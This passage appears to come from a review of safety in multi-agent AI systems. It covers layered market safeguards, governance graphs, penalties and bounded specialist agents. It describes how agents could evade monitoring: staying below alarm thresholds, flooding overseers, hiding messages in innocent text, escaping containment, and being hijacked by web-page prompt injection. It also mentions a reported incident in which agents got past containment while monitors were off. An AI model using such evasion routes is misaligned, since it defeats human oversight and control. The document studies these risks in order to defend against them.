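Designers may be able to avoid the problem in some cases. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) shows that in particular games, designers can make agents accept correction by giving them suitable beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the person is. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that agents that can communicate might agree to wait, but might also mislead one another. All of this is theory about idealised agents, and none of it tests whether teams of language models behave this way.

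### Safeguards for whole groups

Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, want agents to trade services in a controlled market with four layers of protection. They acknowledge weaknesses in each:

| Layer | Examples | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | a walled-off environment, automatic halts, deposits that agents forfeit for misconduct | agents are useful only if they can affect the outside world, and every channel for doing so is also a possible way out |
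| Safety of each agent | entry tests, a reliable way to stop the agent | safety checks cost time and money, so careless agents may undercut safer ones |
| Monitoring | live tracking of risks, independent human overseers | agents may stay just below the alarm thresholds, or overwhelm people with requests |
| Regulation | legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power | powerful people, or the agents themselves, may take over the central institutions |

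Proposed remedies for some of these weaknesses include safety certificates that let careful agents charge more and alarm thresholds that agents cannot see. Many of the measures exist only as proposals.

The plan relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one event in 100 defeats every layer for the same reason, at least 100 times as many get through. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, the agents got past their containment during tests where the company's reasoning monitors were not running, so two protections were missing at once.

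Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, build on this work with a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what monitors can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. They want to make following the rules each agent's best option, even if training has given it unintended goals. But a penalty works only if monitors catch enough violations. If breaking a rule gains an agent 100 and monitors catch 5% of violations, the fine has to exceed 2,000 to deter it. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents can hide messages in innocent-looking text, which would make detection harder.

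Both proposals aim mainly at agents that can gain from misbehaving. They would help the sepsis team less, because its members gained nothing from missing patients. That team needed somebody to run the finished program, and a penalty on individual coders might only have encouraged them to work only on their own parts.

Companies that run groups of agents can also take simpler precautions, such as limiting how many agents run at once and how far they can delegate work, and isolating agents so that one failure does not spread. They can test the whole group even if every member has passed its own tests. Anderson found that such tests are still rare in the system cards that developers publish with new models. A system card could report the gap between single agents and teams, but it would need to cover several tasks, since Mythos Preview would look the worst or the best of the five Claude models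 depending on whether its developer chose the sepsis task or the recommender. It should report the worst runs as well as the average, as Srinivasan and colleagues did.

### The case for narrow specialists

Some researchers think well-designed groups could be safer than a single powerful model. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents with deliberately limited abilities, information and permissions. A general model may have the skills to manipulate people as well as the skills its users want, and developers find it hard to remove the harmful skills without damaging the useful ones. A specialized agent that only extracts figures from documents can do less harm, and testers can check it against a much shorter list of requirements.

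Limiting an agent's permissions can also prevent some attacks. If an office assistant can read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages, an attacker could use a web page to instruct it to send the files to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would not give one agent all three permissions. They would also separate planning from execution, and proposing an action from approving it. People could then inspect the messages between agents, which are easier to read than a model's internal calculations. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues also think a group may be easier to govern than a single system.

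Dividing the permissions is not enough. One agent could read the malicious page and pass on its instructions, another could supply the files, and a third could send them. The group could then do what none of its members could do alone, just as Spera's two agents could book a trip only together. The designers would also have to restrict what the agents can pass to one another.

Hyland and colleagues also concede that interactions between simple agents can be hard to predict, that some tasks need broad ability, and that useful skills cannot always be separated from dangerous ones. An orchestrator that sees everything and directs everyone could also become the powerful general system they want to avoid, so they suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties or using several that check one another. They argue these problems are at least more familiar, because people have long experience of governing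 firms, markets and other groups.

The sepsis experiment does not test this proposal, because each coder had a narrow assignment but ran on a general model. It does suggest a drawback of narrow roles, since nobody may look after the whole program. Specialist models might do even worse, because a coder with no medical knowledge might not recognise a missed sepsis case as a serious failure. The most successful remedy also conflicts with the proposal, because it gave one agent a view of the whole program and authority to change any part of it. A compromise would be a safety lead that can inspect everything and stop a release but cannot edit the others' work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only a lead with editing rights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain without those rights.
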